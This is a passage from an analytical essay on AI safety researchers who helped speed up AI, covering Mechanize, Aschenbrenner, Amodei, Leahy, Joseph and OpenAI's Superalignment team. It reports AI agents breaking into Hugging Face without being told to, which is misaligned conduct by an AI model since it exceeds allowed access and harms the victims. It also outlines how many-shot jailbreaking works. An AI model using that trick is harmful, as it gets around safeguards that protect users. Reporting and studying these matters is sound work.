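In November 2025, the founders set out their view of the risks in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI system to evolution. They argue that natural selection favoured people who had children, yet people came to like ice cream, so a trained system might end up with goals that nobody intended. Barnett and colleagues replied that evolution can change only genes, which hold none of what a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every parameter in a network. They therefore expected an AI system's behaviour to follow its training much more closely than human behaviour follows natural selection.

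They also rejected the claim that people will get only one chance to align a superintelligent system. They expected AI systems to pass through a long middle stage in which the systems, like Microsoft, could sometimes resist control but couldn't take over the world. During this stage people could find and fix problems, as OpenAI had done from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

This is their best argument, though it doesn't fully answer the worry. Critics reply that practice on weaker systems can't prove a method will work on the first system strong enough to win a conflict with people. Eight months after the essay, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and both sides could cite the incident as support. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company, but OpenAI discovered the break-in and could respond.

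The essay is less useful against people with moderate fears, such as Paul Christiano, because they could still be right even if Yudkowsky's near-certainty is wrong. In a 2024 online discussion, Barnett himself had put the chance of catastrophe this century at under 20%, and even half that risk would make most people cautious about other technologies.

The dispute is partly about how much risk to accept and whose lives to count. Sevilla said he would refuse to delay AI by 100 years even if this cut the risk of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knows would be dead by then. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If AI could prevent all those deaths, someone who counted only people now alive would accept a year's delay only if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who also counted future generations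 would accept much longer delays for much smaller reductions in risk.

### If the path of technology is fixed

In October 2025 the founders gave a further reason in *The future of AI is already written*. They argued that physics and economics largely determine the order in which people discover technologies, and that people adopt whatever gives them a large advantage. As evidence they cited discoveries that different people made independently, and the similar tools and institutions of civilisations that had no contact with each other. On this view full automation will come whatever anyone wants, and the founders could only choose whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

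The argument justifies Mechanize less than it seems to. If the company could hardly change when automation arrives, it could bring little benefit. But if it could bring automation forward by several years, the timing isn't fixed, and its critics care about timing, as critics of scaling did.

### Were the critics right to feel betrayed?

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor", Dyos reported. Another X user thought the launch nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had fed directly into capabilities work. Oliver Habryka wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch for its benchmarks. That was a fair question about conflicts of interest, though nobody showed that the founders had taken anything from Epoch.

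Epoch had already lost some trust over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch did not say so publicly until December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have been more open. The FrontierMath arrangement is better evidence than the Mechanize launch that Epoch's neutral measurements had become useful to developers.

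However, such measurements help people on every side. Sevilla disagreed with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI escapes human control, but pointed out that it relied heavily on Epoch's work. Epoch's charts were public, so safety researchers, investors and governments could all use them, as they had used Amodei and Danny Hernandez's chart in 2018.

The charge of betrayal is weakest against Barnett. In September 2023, while at Epoch, he published an essay opposing an indefinite pause in AI development. Anyone who followed his writing would have known he did not share the usual safety views. There is less public evidence of Besiroglu's and Erdil's earlier views, though one listener thought their scepticism was obvious from Epoch's podcasts before the launch.

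A Mechanize investor gave a different defense of the company, saying he worried more about labs trying to create what Amodei calls "geniuses in a data center" than about AI that does ordinary jobs. The distinction was reasonable when Mechanize planned to automate the whole economy. But Mechanize began with programming, the skill most useful for building better AI, and one of its founders then joined a frontier lab.

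### Does this count as drift?

The founders left one job for another and publicly announced what they were doing, so their move wasn't gradual and doesn't count as role drift. Epoch continued to measure and forecast AI, so its work didn't change much either.

Barnett's beliefs seem to have changed more than his job did. In 2019 he wrote several posts on how to stop AI systems from causing side effects, one of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. By 2023 he thought the harm from delay was a strong argument against a pause. Someone who changes their mind after reading the evidence has done nothing wrong, though they may be mistaken.

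Others from the same circle did not turn to speeding AI up. Six people wrote Epoch's best-known early paper, a 2022 study of the compute used to train AI models. One of them, Besiroglu, co-founded Mechanize, but Marius Hobbhahn started Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Lennart Heim went into AI policy. The other three, including Sevilla, were still at Epoch when Mechanize launched.

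### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner had closer ties to AI safety than Mechanize's founders did. In 2022 he was paid to help give out money at the FTX Future Fund, which used a cryptocurrency fortune to fund AI safety and other causes until the FTX exchange collapsed that November. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligent AI, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike.

There he co-wrote *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as good as GPT-2, many of which were wrong. When the training also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was clearly alignment research, though nobody could be sure the result would hold for superintelligent systems.

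OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He told Patel he had only shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts. He believed a major reason for his dismissal was a memo he had sent the board about weak security.

Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the future of AI. He estimated that compute and better algorithms were each adding about half an order of magnitude a year to the effective scale of training. Over four years this would give

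$$10^{(0.5 + 0.5) \times 4} = 10{,}000$$

times as much, and he thought that AI able to do an AI researcher's job was plausible by 2027. He relied partly on Epoch's data.

Aschenbrenner's reasons differ sharply from Mechanize's. He treated superintelligence as a serious danger and alignment as an unsolved problem, though he expected researchers to solve it. He wanted the American government to take charge, protect the laboratories from spies and stay ahead of China, partly so that it could use some of its lead time for safety work. Amodei had made much the same argument about lead time for GPT-3. Aschenbrenner's version has the same weakness, because a country that announces a race may encourage its rival to speed up.

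Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund named after the essay. By August 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% in the first half of the year, according to the Wall Street Journal. Its backers included Collison, Gross and Nat Friedman, who had also invested in Mechanize. The fund mostly bought shares in listed companies likely to profit from AI, such as chipmakers and power suppliers. Buying existing shares gives a company no new money, so the fund probably sped up AI less than its size suggests. Its direct investments in young companies may have sped up AI more, and the essay may have had a larger effect still by persuading other investors.

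He now had a financial interest in his forecasts, but he hadn't invented his views to suit the fund. In a 2020 paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, he had argued that faster growth might make humanity safer, because richer societies spend more on safety. A simple version of the argument assumes that each level of technology $x$ carries a yearly risk $\delta(x)$, and that society climbs $g$ levels a year. The total risk is then roughly

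$$R = \int \frac{\delta(x)}{g}\, dx.$$

Doubling the growth rate $g$ halves the time spent at each dangerous level, and so halves the total risk. This makes sense for a danger that lasts as long as a technology does, such as nuclear war. It fails if the danger comes from taking a particular step, such as switching on the first superintelligent system, because faster growth doesn't remove the step and leaves less time to prepare for it. Aschenbrenner had defended faster growth before he worked on alignment, so his career is hard to call a drift from safety to speeding AI up.

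### What do safety grantees owe their funders?

A grant agreement normally requires people to spend the money on its stated purpose but doesn't restrict what they do after they leave. In California, where much of the industry is based, courts won't enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. Restricting their later work would also be bad for research. If forecasters risked their careers by concluding that AI was fairly safe, they would have a reason to avoid that conclusion, and nobody should trust their forecasts.

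Grantees owe funders an honest account of their views when they ask for money, but it is harder to say what they owe if those views change later. In early 2023 Epoch was raising funds to last until September 2025, so in 2025 it may have spent money that people gave when its leaders were more worried about AI. One person in the debate over Mechanize suggested that a charity in this position might have to return unspent money, or pass it on, if its donors wouldn't have given it had they known what was coming. He compared such a charity to a left-wing campaign group that moves to the centre and keeps spending left-wing donors' money.

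The comparison only partly fits, because campaign donors pay for advocacy, while Epoch's donors paid for data and forecasts, which they received. Epoch probably didn't owe them a refund, but a large change in its director's views was worth telling them about. Sevilla said he had tried to be open about it.

No major safety funder is known to have changed its grant terms because of Mechanize. Some commenters wanted safety organisations to hire people who shared the organisations' values, but a forecasting institute needs people who disagree. Others thought funders should assess the whole organisation as well as its proposal, which would at least prevent surprises.

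A conflict-of-interest rule would be more practical. Funders could require researchers to tell their employer as soon as they plan to start an AI company, and to stop using unpublished data from then on. Dyos reported that Besiroglu and Erdil expected to stay at Epoch, a charity that measures AI, for about a month after the launch of Mechanize, their company meant to speed AI up. Barnett had already left Epoch by the launch.

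## How do the researchers judge their own part in hindsight?

Mechanize's founders openly wanted to speed up AI. Whether they would do it again is a harder question for the researchers who built GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of concern for safety, and their public answers often address something narrower, such as their present company's record. The table gives some of their judgements, with dates, along with those of Connor Leahy and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two people outside the big laboratories whose work or ideas also helped advance AI.

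| Person | Date | What he judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | January 2023 | His research on human feedback | Right, at a small cost in time |
| Dario Amodei | August 2023 | Building frontier models | Right on balance, with large effects both ways |
| Dario Amodei | November 2026 | Anthropic's first six years | Right, despite many mistakes |
| Jack Clark | June 2024 | OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 | Right about the dangers, wrong about the timing |
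| Connor Leahy | 2022 | Publishing a smaller model like GPT-3 | Probably right, possibly a mistake |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2008 | His early wish to build AI quickly | A mistake |

None of the researchers in the table fully approves of his own work. Only one calls his work a plain mistake, and he was writing about plans that never produced results.

### Amodei in 2023 and 2026

In 2023 Patel asked Amodei what Anthropic would do once a single training run cost $10 billion. Amodei saw three possibilities. Anthropic could stop building frontier models and study weaker ones, though he doubted it would learn much that way. It could find the money and accept the trade-offs, which he called "net positive, but have a lot in both directions". Or the models might become so dangerous that companies or governments chose to scale more slowly, which he said Anthropic would support. By late 2026 Anthropic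 had found the money and accepted the trade-offs, and Amodei was campaigning for slower scaling, so he has been fairly consistent on this point.

Amodei also acknowledged side effects. When Patel suggested that Anthropic was drawing physicists into AI who might later leave to start their own companies, Amodei replied that anyone who decides to build frontier models has to accept many effects of this kind. He gave the chips used for training as another example: "we're causing GPUs to exist." He thought much of this would have happened anyway, but not all of it. His remark about GPUs supports the critics, who answer the overhang argument by saying that laboratories increase the supply of chips by buying them.

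In November 2026 Amodei was more confident, writing that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy". He described the company's aim as making the total risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. This is the right comparison, but nobody can observe the world without Anthropic. In the same passage he admitted to "many mistakes" without naming any, so a reader can't tell whether they were errors in carrying out the strategy or evidence against it.

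He also leaves out of his verdict the work that critics hold against him most. He recalls in the essay a "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", but the essay then moves from his 2016 safety research to the founding of Anthropic without mentioning GPT-2 or GPT-3. Anthropic's later record couldn't justify those models in any case. If the company has made its rivals more careful, it may only be repairing some of the harm its founders did in 2020.

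Amodei's claims about what he has given up for caution are easier to check. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said that Anthropic had held back the first Claude because it didn't want to "kick off a race". He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences" but had set the company's culture. In a profile reposted by Readwise, however, he conceded that "you can't really fight the market head-on". By then investors had given Anthropic $14 billion, most of it after the Claude delay, its best-known sacrifice.

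### Hernandez and Clark

Danny Hernandez, who made the 2018 compute chart with Amodei, talked about his career to Clearer Thinking in 2023 almost entirely in terms of how meaningful it was. At the video-streaming company Twitch, he had been excited about making something big but less sure how much good it did. Then he heard Holden Karnofsky speak at a conference and felt Karnofsky was calling on him personally to work on AI. He compared this to how scientists felt when they came forward after the Chernobyl disaster. He said he had made no real sacrifices and that it was "all good".

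He said that he tried to speed up safety more than capabilities, and that he could have spent much more time getting people excited about AI but chose not to. That leaves open whether he thinks the chart or his scaling research sped AI up, although he had pointed out in 2020 that a chip company could show the chart to investors. By 2023 he was working on alignment, which might reflect a judgement about his earlier work, but people change subjects for many reasons.

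Hernandez also told Clearer Thinking that people seldom ask how far they live up to their own values, because the question is "deeply uncomfortable". His remark applies to everyone in his position, and someone who has found a calling has even more reason to avoid the question.

Clark looked back on GPT-2 in his newsletter, *Import AI*, in June 2024. He thought people had eventually misused language models in the ways OpenAI had warned of, but years later and with much better models. He concluded that people can foresee a danger and still be badly wrong about when it will arrive. Clark, whose job is to advise governments about AI, had also become warier of policies that depend on a confident forecast. He was judging how OpenAI had warned people about GPT-2, not whether it should have built the model.

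### Connor Leahy and open models

Leahy was an amateur when he rebuilt GPT-2 in his dormitory room as a student in 2019. He told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that he had been able to build such a system without understanding it. He had planned to publish his version, but people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded him not to, because it would set a bad precedent for anyone copying a model that its developer had withheld. His copy was also worse than the original, so little was lost when he didn't publish it.

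The following year Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who built open models in the style of GPT-3. Accounts of their motives differ. According to the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*, the project began as a joke among bored enthusiasts during the pandemic, when Leahy proposed to "give OpenAI a run for their money". Biderman, who later ran EleutherAI, told American senators that its founders thought OpenAI was holding back research by not releasing GPT-3. Leahy himself has stressed alignment. If the joke came first, the volunteers probably found, or at least sharpened, the safety reason once the project was under way.

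Still, he argued for it in some detail in 2022. He recalled alignment researchers asking why he didn't just study GPT-2 and challenging him to name three experiments that needed a bigger model. He said he could have named three, but he had learned most from building large models and examining them closely, which nobody can plan as a list of experiments. Amodei had given a narrower reason for wanting GPT-2, which was that he already had a method he wanted to test on it.

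Leahy also gave a verdict on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that EleutherAI released in 2021. He said that the release might have been a mistake, though he didn't think it was, and he offered several pieces of evidence:

- Interpretability researchers had used GPT-J for work he admired, and the safety group Redwood Research had used an earlier EleutherAI model.
- Of the five core members who changed jobs because of EleutherAI, four went into alignment.
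- EleutherAI had kept two discoveries secret for a time. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having the model write out its reasoning first.
- By his estimate, 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the leading laboratories then knew that such a model was possible.

The first point is the strongest, because outsiders can look up the research. The second covers only people inside EleutherAI and leaves out everyone who downloaded its models to build products. The 99% figure is a guess, and it puts nearly all the blame on OpenAI. But GPT-J had only about a thirtieth of GPT-3's parameters and came out a year later, so the leading laboratories can't have learned much from it.

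A year later Leahy sounded very different. Greenberg (2023), in *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, interviewed him about programs such as AutoGPT, which run a language model in a loop to make plans and act on them. Leahy had worried about such programs for years but had mostly kept quiet to avoid spreading the idea. He recalled a visitor to his group's online chat who had connected an open model to his computer's command line and watched it try to install software. He wanted researchers to stop publishing, and he dismissed the argument that competition left people no choice, telling Greenberg, "You can just not do it."

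According to Modern CTO, he led Conjecture, the alignment company he founded, until 2026. He now works for ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs lawmakers, and argues that the safest course might be to ban superintelligence.

This is a real change of view about what others should do, but not quite a confession. EleutherAI had never believed in publishing everything, and a person can consistently think that a 2021 model was safe to release and that 2026 models are not. But Leahy had defended EleutherAI partly by saying that the big laboratories already knew everything important, and by 2023 he was rejecting a very similar excuse.

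### Yudkowsky and the first AGI companies

Yudkowsky has never trained a large model, but his warnings helped to inspire people who did. DT Next reported that in 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, who became their first major backer. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. He added that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people in every area. The introduction to Thiel is better evidence of Yudkowsky's influence, because it was a specific act with a known result, while Altman may well have enjoyed saying this about one of his fiercest critics.

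In a remark collected by QuoteWise, Yudkowsky said that OpenAI came out of a conference about the danger of AI and was "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He thought the founders had tried to stop a secret elite from controlling AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it. Big Think quotes him as saying that on the day OpenAI launched, he "realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive this".

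Judging what other people did after hearing Yudkowsky's warnings does not settle whether he should have spread them so widely or helped DeepMind find money. In one online discussion, a participant said that Yudkowsky had admitted to making matters much worse by his own standards, mainly by getting people interested in AI. Another participant remembered only something vaguely similar and thought that, if Yudkowsky had said it, he was wrong. This person argued that without Yudkowsky, the leaders in AI might have been financial firms or big technology companies with no interest in safety.

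Yudkowsky made a much clearer retraction earlier in his life. In 2000 he helped to found the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, originally to build advanced AI sooner. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. In a series of essays in 2008 he explained how he had come to see this as a serious error. He had built nothing powerful and had no customers or shareholders, so he had far less to lose by changing his mind than a founder of Anthropic would have now.

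### Regret from people who came to safety late

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the basic research behind modern neural networks, have expressed regret more openly. Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it. The same month, Bengio told the BBC that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how quickly AI would advance.

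After winning a Nobel Prize in October 2024, Hinton distinguished two kinds of regret. One is guilt about doing something you knew at the time was wrong, and the other is sorrow that a reasonable decision may turn out badly. He said he felt only the second kind and would do the same again in the same circumstances.

Amodei and Christiano can't defend themselves by saying that the risk hadn't occurred to them, because they published a paper on the dangers of AI in 2016, before they did the work that critics complain about. They have to argue that the work was right even though they knew about the risk. They could still have misjudged how fast rivals would follow or how large a model their safety methods needed, and Christiano has admitted to misjudging the model size. Hinton and Bengio can also express regret more easily because neither runs a company that sells AI.

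### How much are these judgements worth?

Amodei published his verdict on Anthropic shortly after its shares began trading. Writing that the strategy had failed might have alarmed staff and investors and invited lawsuits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already argued in September that Amodei's worry about AI was genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was not worried enough to delay going public. This is weak evidence, since a man who sincerely believed that Anthropic made the industry safer would also want it to be well funded, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside.

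Critics also have commitments. Karpf admitted that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally, because whether readers find it responsible or self-serving depends on whether they already trust Amodei. Karpf has argued since 2022 that money determines the direction a new technology takes. Another critic, who called Anthropic's founders moderate accelerationists, said his analysis was not balanced.

A small calculation shows why a founder's defence of his own work should change few minds. Suppose that he would defend it in public 95% of the time if it had done good, and 85% of the time if it had done harm. A listener who starts with no opinion either way should then believe that it did good with a probability of

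$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.85} \approx 53\%.$$

If he admits instead that it did harm, the listener should believe him with a probability of

$$\frac{0.15}{0.15 + 0.05} = 75\%.$$

The percentages are invented, but whenever people are under strong pressure to defend themselves, their defence provides almost no evidence, while an admission provides a good deal.

By this standard, Amodei's passing remarks about chips and the market deserve more weight than his formal verdict, because they gave his critics arguments and gained him little except a reputation for candour. Some admissions benefit the speaker more than they seem to, since anyone who regrets speeding up AI is also claiming to have influenced its development. Leahy's story of building a GPT-2 in his bedroom probably helps him with lawmakers, who are more likely to listen to a builder who changed his mind than to someone who was always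 against AI.

Honest people can also misjudge their own influence, and Amodei has been unusually open about his mistakes. He told Patel that most of his theoretical predictions had been wrong and that his record on commercial questions, such as when AI products would take off, was "terrible". To know whether GPT-3 did more good than harm, he would have to answer the same kind of commercial question about a world in which OpenAI never built it.

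Amodei has also given others a standard to judge him by. When Patel asked which Manhattan Project scientist he most respected, he chose Leo Szilard, who saw early that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, kept the idea quiet and assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty. Amodei said that Szilard had partly inspired him to show his memo "The Big Blob of Compute" to only a few people, and that he showed other documents to almost no one. But in 2020 he helped publish the scaling laws and a detailed account of GPT-3. If Szilard was right to be secretive, it is hard to see why those papers were any safer to publish than the memo, since they contained the measurements it lacked.

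In the same interview, Amodei said he had seen people damage their judgement by depending on a crowd's approval. He thought some well-known sceptics of deep learning had changed their minds but could not say so because their followers expected scepticism. He kept a low profile for that reason, and asked people to look at a company's incentives more than its chief executive, since "friendly faces can be misleading". He now writes long public essays as the head of a listed company, and his own advice is a good reason to read them with care.

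Outside evaluators could judge some points in the researchers' place, such as whether Anthropic keeps its promises. Karpf doubts that they would stay independent. He argued that if they earned a fifth of what the staff around them earned, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company. If Anthropic's backers matched staff pay, the evaluators would depend on the people they were meant to check. He compared this to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop a huge fraud. Better pay from a government might solve that problem. But even an independent evaluator at Anthropic would find no record of what Google or Microsoft would have built if OpenAI had stopped at GPT-2.

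## How do labs turn safety researchers into capability leaders?

Nick Joseph applied to OpenAI three times before it hired him for its safety team in 2020. By 2024 he was running the pretraining of Anthropic's Claude models. He says that nobody told him to stop working on safety, and that he moved into this work because a new company needed it done, he was good at it, and he trusted the company's founders.

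### Nick Joseph's route to pretraining

In 2016 Joseph was an intern at GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the most effective charities, and planned a career in the economics of poverty. Some people there told him to worry about superintelligent AI instead. In May 2024 he told Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that he had at first thought they were crazy. But he kept losing the argument, and after a few years he changed fields. He went to Vicarious, a company that had turned from general AI towards robotics, to learn how to do research.

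80,000 Hours then urged him to start working on safety directly. While OpenAI was rejecting him, Vicarious let him spend half his time reading safety papers, and he summarized papers for an alignment newsletter. This is good evidence that safety motivated him, because he did it before he had any capability work to defend.

OpenAI's safety team assigned Nicholas Joseph to work on models that write code. He found them frightening because a model that can program has taken a first step towards improving itself, and he wanted to know how fast they would progress so that safety researchers could prepare. About eight months later, most of the team's leaders left, many of them to start Anthropic, and he went too. *Nicholas Joseph*, a short career profile on The Org, dates his time at OpenAI from May 2020 to January 2021, which matches his account.

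Anthropic had no code for training models, so everyone wrote some. Joseph found he was best at making it run faster. He did that for a while, then took over the pretraining team when it had five members. By the time he spoke to Wiblin, he managed more than 40 people.

Joseph was still leading pretraining in May 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, joined his team. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy's job was to start a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. Two months earlier, Karpathy had left a coding agent to work on a small model's training code for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Joseph had begun studying code models six years earlier because he was afraid of AI that improves itself, and people on his team were now using Claude to build its successors.

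### Working with the same models and code

Joseph defends his job mainly by arguing that safety research often depends on advances in capability. His example is many-shot jailbreaking, a trick that Anthropic's safety researchers studied in 2024. A user fills a very long prompt with made-up exchanges in which an assistant answers dangerous questions, then adds a dangerous question of their own. The model follows the pattern and answers it. The researchers could study this only because models could by then process very long prompts.

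But long prompts also made the trick possible, and Anthropic had been among the first companies to offer them. The safety team was partly studying a weakness that its own company's progress had created. The trick also worked on other companies' models, so researchers could have studied it without Anthropic training a model of its own.

Wiblin raised a broader objection, that safety researchers still had a lot of work to do on the models they already had. Joseph agreed, but he expected the most useful safety work to come in the last year before AI reached human level, when researchers would know what they were dealing with, and he wanted Anthropic to have the best models then. This argument supports being at the frontier in that final year more strongly than it supports having been there in 2021, unless a company that falls behind can never catch up, which is what Anthropic's founders believed.

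Shared code has a similar effect. A researcher who makes training twice as fast gives the company the same benefit as doubling its chips. Under the 2020 scaling law, doubling the compute lowers a model's loss by about 3%, since $2^{-0.05} \approx 0.97$, and the speedup applies to every later run. It helps both safety experiments and the next commercial model, but most of the compute goes to the commercial model. Joseph said that pretraining had often taken about 99% of the compute used to train a model.

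He also noticed that researchers avoid subjects where bad tools make experiments slow and painful to set up. A laboratory has good reason to build its best tools for training and selling models, so this habit probably pulls people towards capability work even when nobody intends it. However, a company can also build good tools for safety research. Anthropic's interpretability team began with toy models of a single layer and within a few years could find recognisable concepts inside a model that customers were using.

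### Skills that fit both jobs

People who worried about AI in 2016 often heard that they needed to be brilliant at mathematics. One Anthropic co-founder who had worked at start-ups, almost certainly Tom Brown, recalled in a recorded conversation among the co-founders that he had told his advisers he wanted to help with AI safety but wasn't great at maths. Some told him he would need to be very good at decision theory. OpenAI told him he could help by doing engineering, which persuaded him to join. Brown later became first author on the GPT-3 paper.

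Daniela Amodei had a similar experience as a manager. She had worked in international development and joined the payments company Stripe to gain skills, expecting to return to development. OpenAI appealed to her as a well-intentioned non-profit that was "a little bit of a mess". There she ran technical teams, some of which worked on scaling. Neither she nor Brown had a speciality that tied them to safety research, and their skills were at least as useful for building large models.

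Brown later taught Joseph this kind of engineering. When Joseph arrived at Anthropic, Brown booked an eight-hour meeting and let Joseph watch him write code to spread a language model's training over many chips, as Brown had done for GPT-3. They then continued in shifts from different time zones. A newcomer who spends his first months this way doesn't learn interpretability, and will be much better at this engineering than at anything else.

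The work was also more rewarding than his earlier work. At Vicarious he had spent years teaching a robot to locate objects so it could pick them up. Getting a language model to write code felt "shockingly easy" by comparison. People who want to be useful tend to stay where their efforts succeed, and in 2020 work on language models succeeded much faster than work on alignment.

The engineers who train a model can also build tests for it, secure it against theft, or speed up interpretability experiments, so their skills alone don't determine which job they do. They end up in pretraining because a company wants them there and they agree.

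### What laboratories reward

OpenAI made Dario Amodei its vice-president of research soon after he proposed the giant training run for GPT-3. Companies promote people for results that executives can easily see, such as a model that writes better than the last one. Joseph told Wiblin that a product team can count users and revenue, while progress on safety is "much fuzzier and harder to measure".

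Studies of technology companies support him. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed people who work on responsible AI for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), and many said they got little credit for that work under their company's performance metrics. Sanna Ali and colleagues found in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) that staff in such jobs struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Their work was hard to quantify, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on.

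These studies were mostly small and covered people concerned with fairness, privacy and similar problems, so they may not apply fully to the safety teams of frontier labs. Ethics specialists who get no support usually give up or leave because they can't take over a training run, whereas safety researchers at OpenAI often could, which gave the company a way to keep them.

The sociologist Robert Merton described a process that may explain some of this. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), he wrote about officials who follow rules so faithfully that they forget what the rules were for. He called this the displacement of goals, in which a means becomes an end in itself. At Anthropic, a model near the frontier was supposed to be a means to safety research. A manager who spends every day trying to improve that model, while competing with rivals who release a new one every few months,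 could easily start to treat improving it as the goal.

One possible example is from early 2024, shortly before Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, when a critical research problem came up that Joseph's team had no time for. He asked Ethan Perez, a leader of the company's safety research, for help. Perez and most of his team left a staff retreat and worked on the problem for two weeks. Joseph said this convinced him that he was "maybe not doing evil", because the safety researchers evidently thought that staying at the frontier mattered.

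This is less reassuring than he suggests. The safety team worked for the same company, shared its theory of how to do good and had just heard from a colleague in trouble, so most people in their position would have helped. But two weeks is short, and Perez went back to safety research, so the episode is a better example of a lab borrowing safety staff than of it turning them into capability leaders.

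A safety policy can tie the two kinds of work together more permanently. Joseph liked Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy because it put safety teams under the same pressure as product teams. If a new model needed stronger safeguards, the company couldn't sell it until they were ready, so executives had a commercial reason to give safety teams what they needed. But the policy also gave those teams a deadline, with colleagues waiting for them to finish. Over time such a team is likely to favour problems that block the next release over problems that might matter in ten years.

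### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's best-known attempt to protect safety research from these pressures was the Superalignment team, which Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led from July 2023. Its task was to find a way to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the compute the company had secured by then.

The team never got close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to people who knew its work and spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Farrow and Marantz (2026) drew on more than a hundred interviews for their New Yorker investigation, *Sam Altman and OpenAI*. One summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, puts the team's share at between 1% and 2%, often on the company's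 oldest hardware.

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never made clear whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, as Quartz noted. The difference matters a great deal when a company is growing. Suppose that OpenAI's supply of compute tripled every year. Ten months after the promise, it would have been

$$3^{10/12} \approx 2.5$$

times as large. A fixed 20% of the July 2023 supply would then be 8% of the total, and a fixed 5% would be 2%. On the generous reading, OpenAI broke its promise badly. On the stingy one, it may have come fairly close to keeping it, but hardly anyone who read the announcement would have expected so little.

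Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for compute, and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into the wider research division.

Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered whether the reorganization could help. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can influence it before it is finished, whereas a separate team may write papers that nobody who trains models reads. The human-feedback work came to affect products this way. But a researcher inside a large division has a manager with other priorities, and outsiders can no longer see how many people are working on safety.

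OpenAI did something similar in early 2026, when it closed its mission alignment team. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist. According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a spokesperson said the other six or seven people were doing similar work elsewhere in the company but couldn't say where. If some of them later move to capability work, people outside OpenAI won't be able to tell when they did.

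A shortage of compute could plausibly push safety researchers towards projects that also help a product, since executives approve those more readily. The Superalignment team is poor evidence for this, because many of its members left instead of changing subject. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. Several, including Leike, went to Anthropic to continue the same research.

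Sam Altman gave a simpler explanation for the departures, telling the New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. This may be true, but even researchers who liked his manner would still have needed chips for their work.

### Co-optation

A laboratory can gain from having safety researchers even if it gives them little power. They reassure regulators and help with recruitment, because many talented people want to work for a company that takes the risks seriously. The sociologist Philip Selznick described a version of this, which he called co-optation, in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and helped farmers in the American South, brought local institutions into its work to avoid local opposition.

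Selznick distinguished between sharing authority and sharing only its appearance. An organisation that needs to look legitimate may give outsiders a title and a seat without letting them decide much, but one that faces people with real power has to let them influence its policy. The Tennessee Valley Authority gave the region's established farming interests that kind of influence, and it ended up weakening some of its own conservation aims to suit them.

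Superalignment looks like the first kind, because it had a famous leader, a public promise and little control over resources. But nobody has shown that OpenAI's leaders set it up for appearances. It may simply have lost an ordinary dispute over chips in a year when ChatGPT needed far more of them than anyone had planned for.

Anthropic is closer to the second kind, since people concerned about safety founded and run it. The influence goes both ways, as it did in Tennessee. Safety researchers can delay a release, and in return they have accepted a commercial plan that requires frequent releases.

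### Friends, shares and silence

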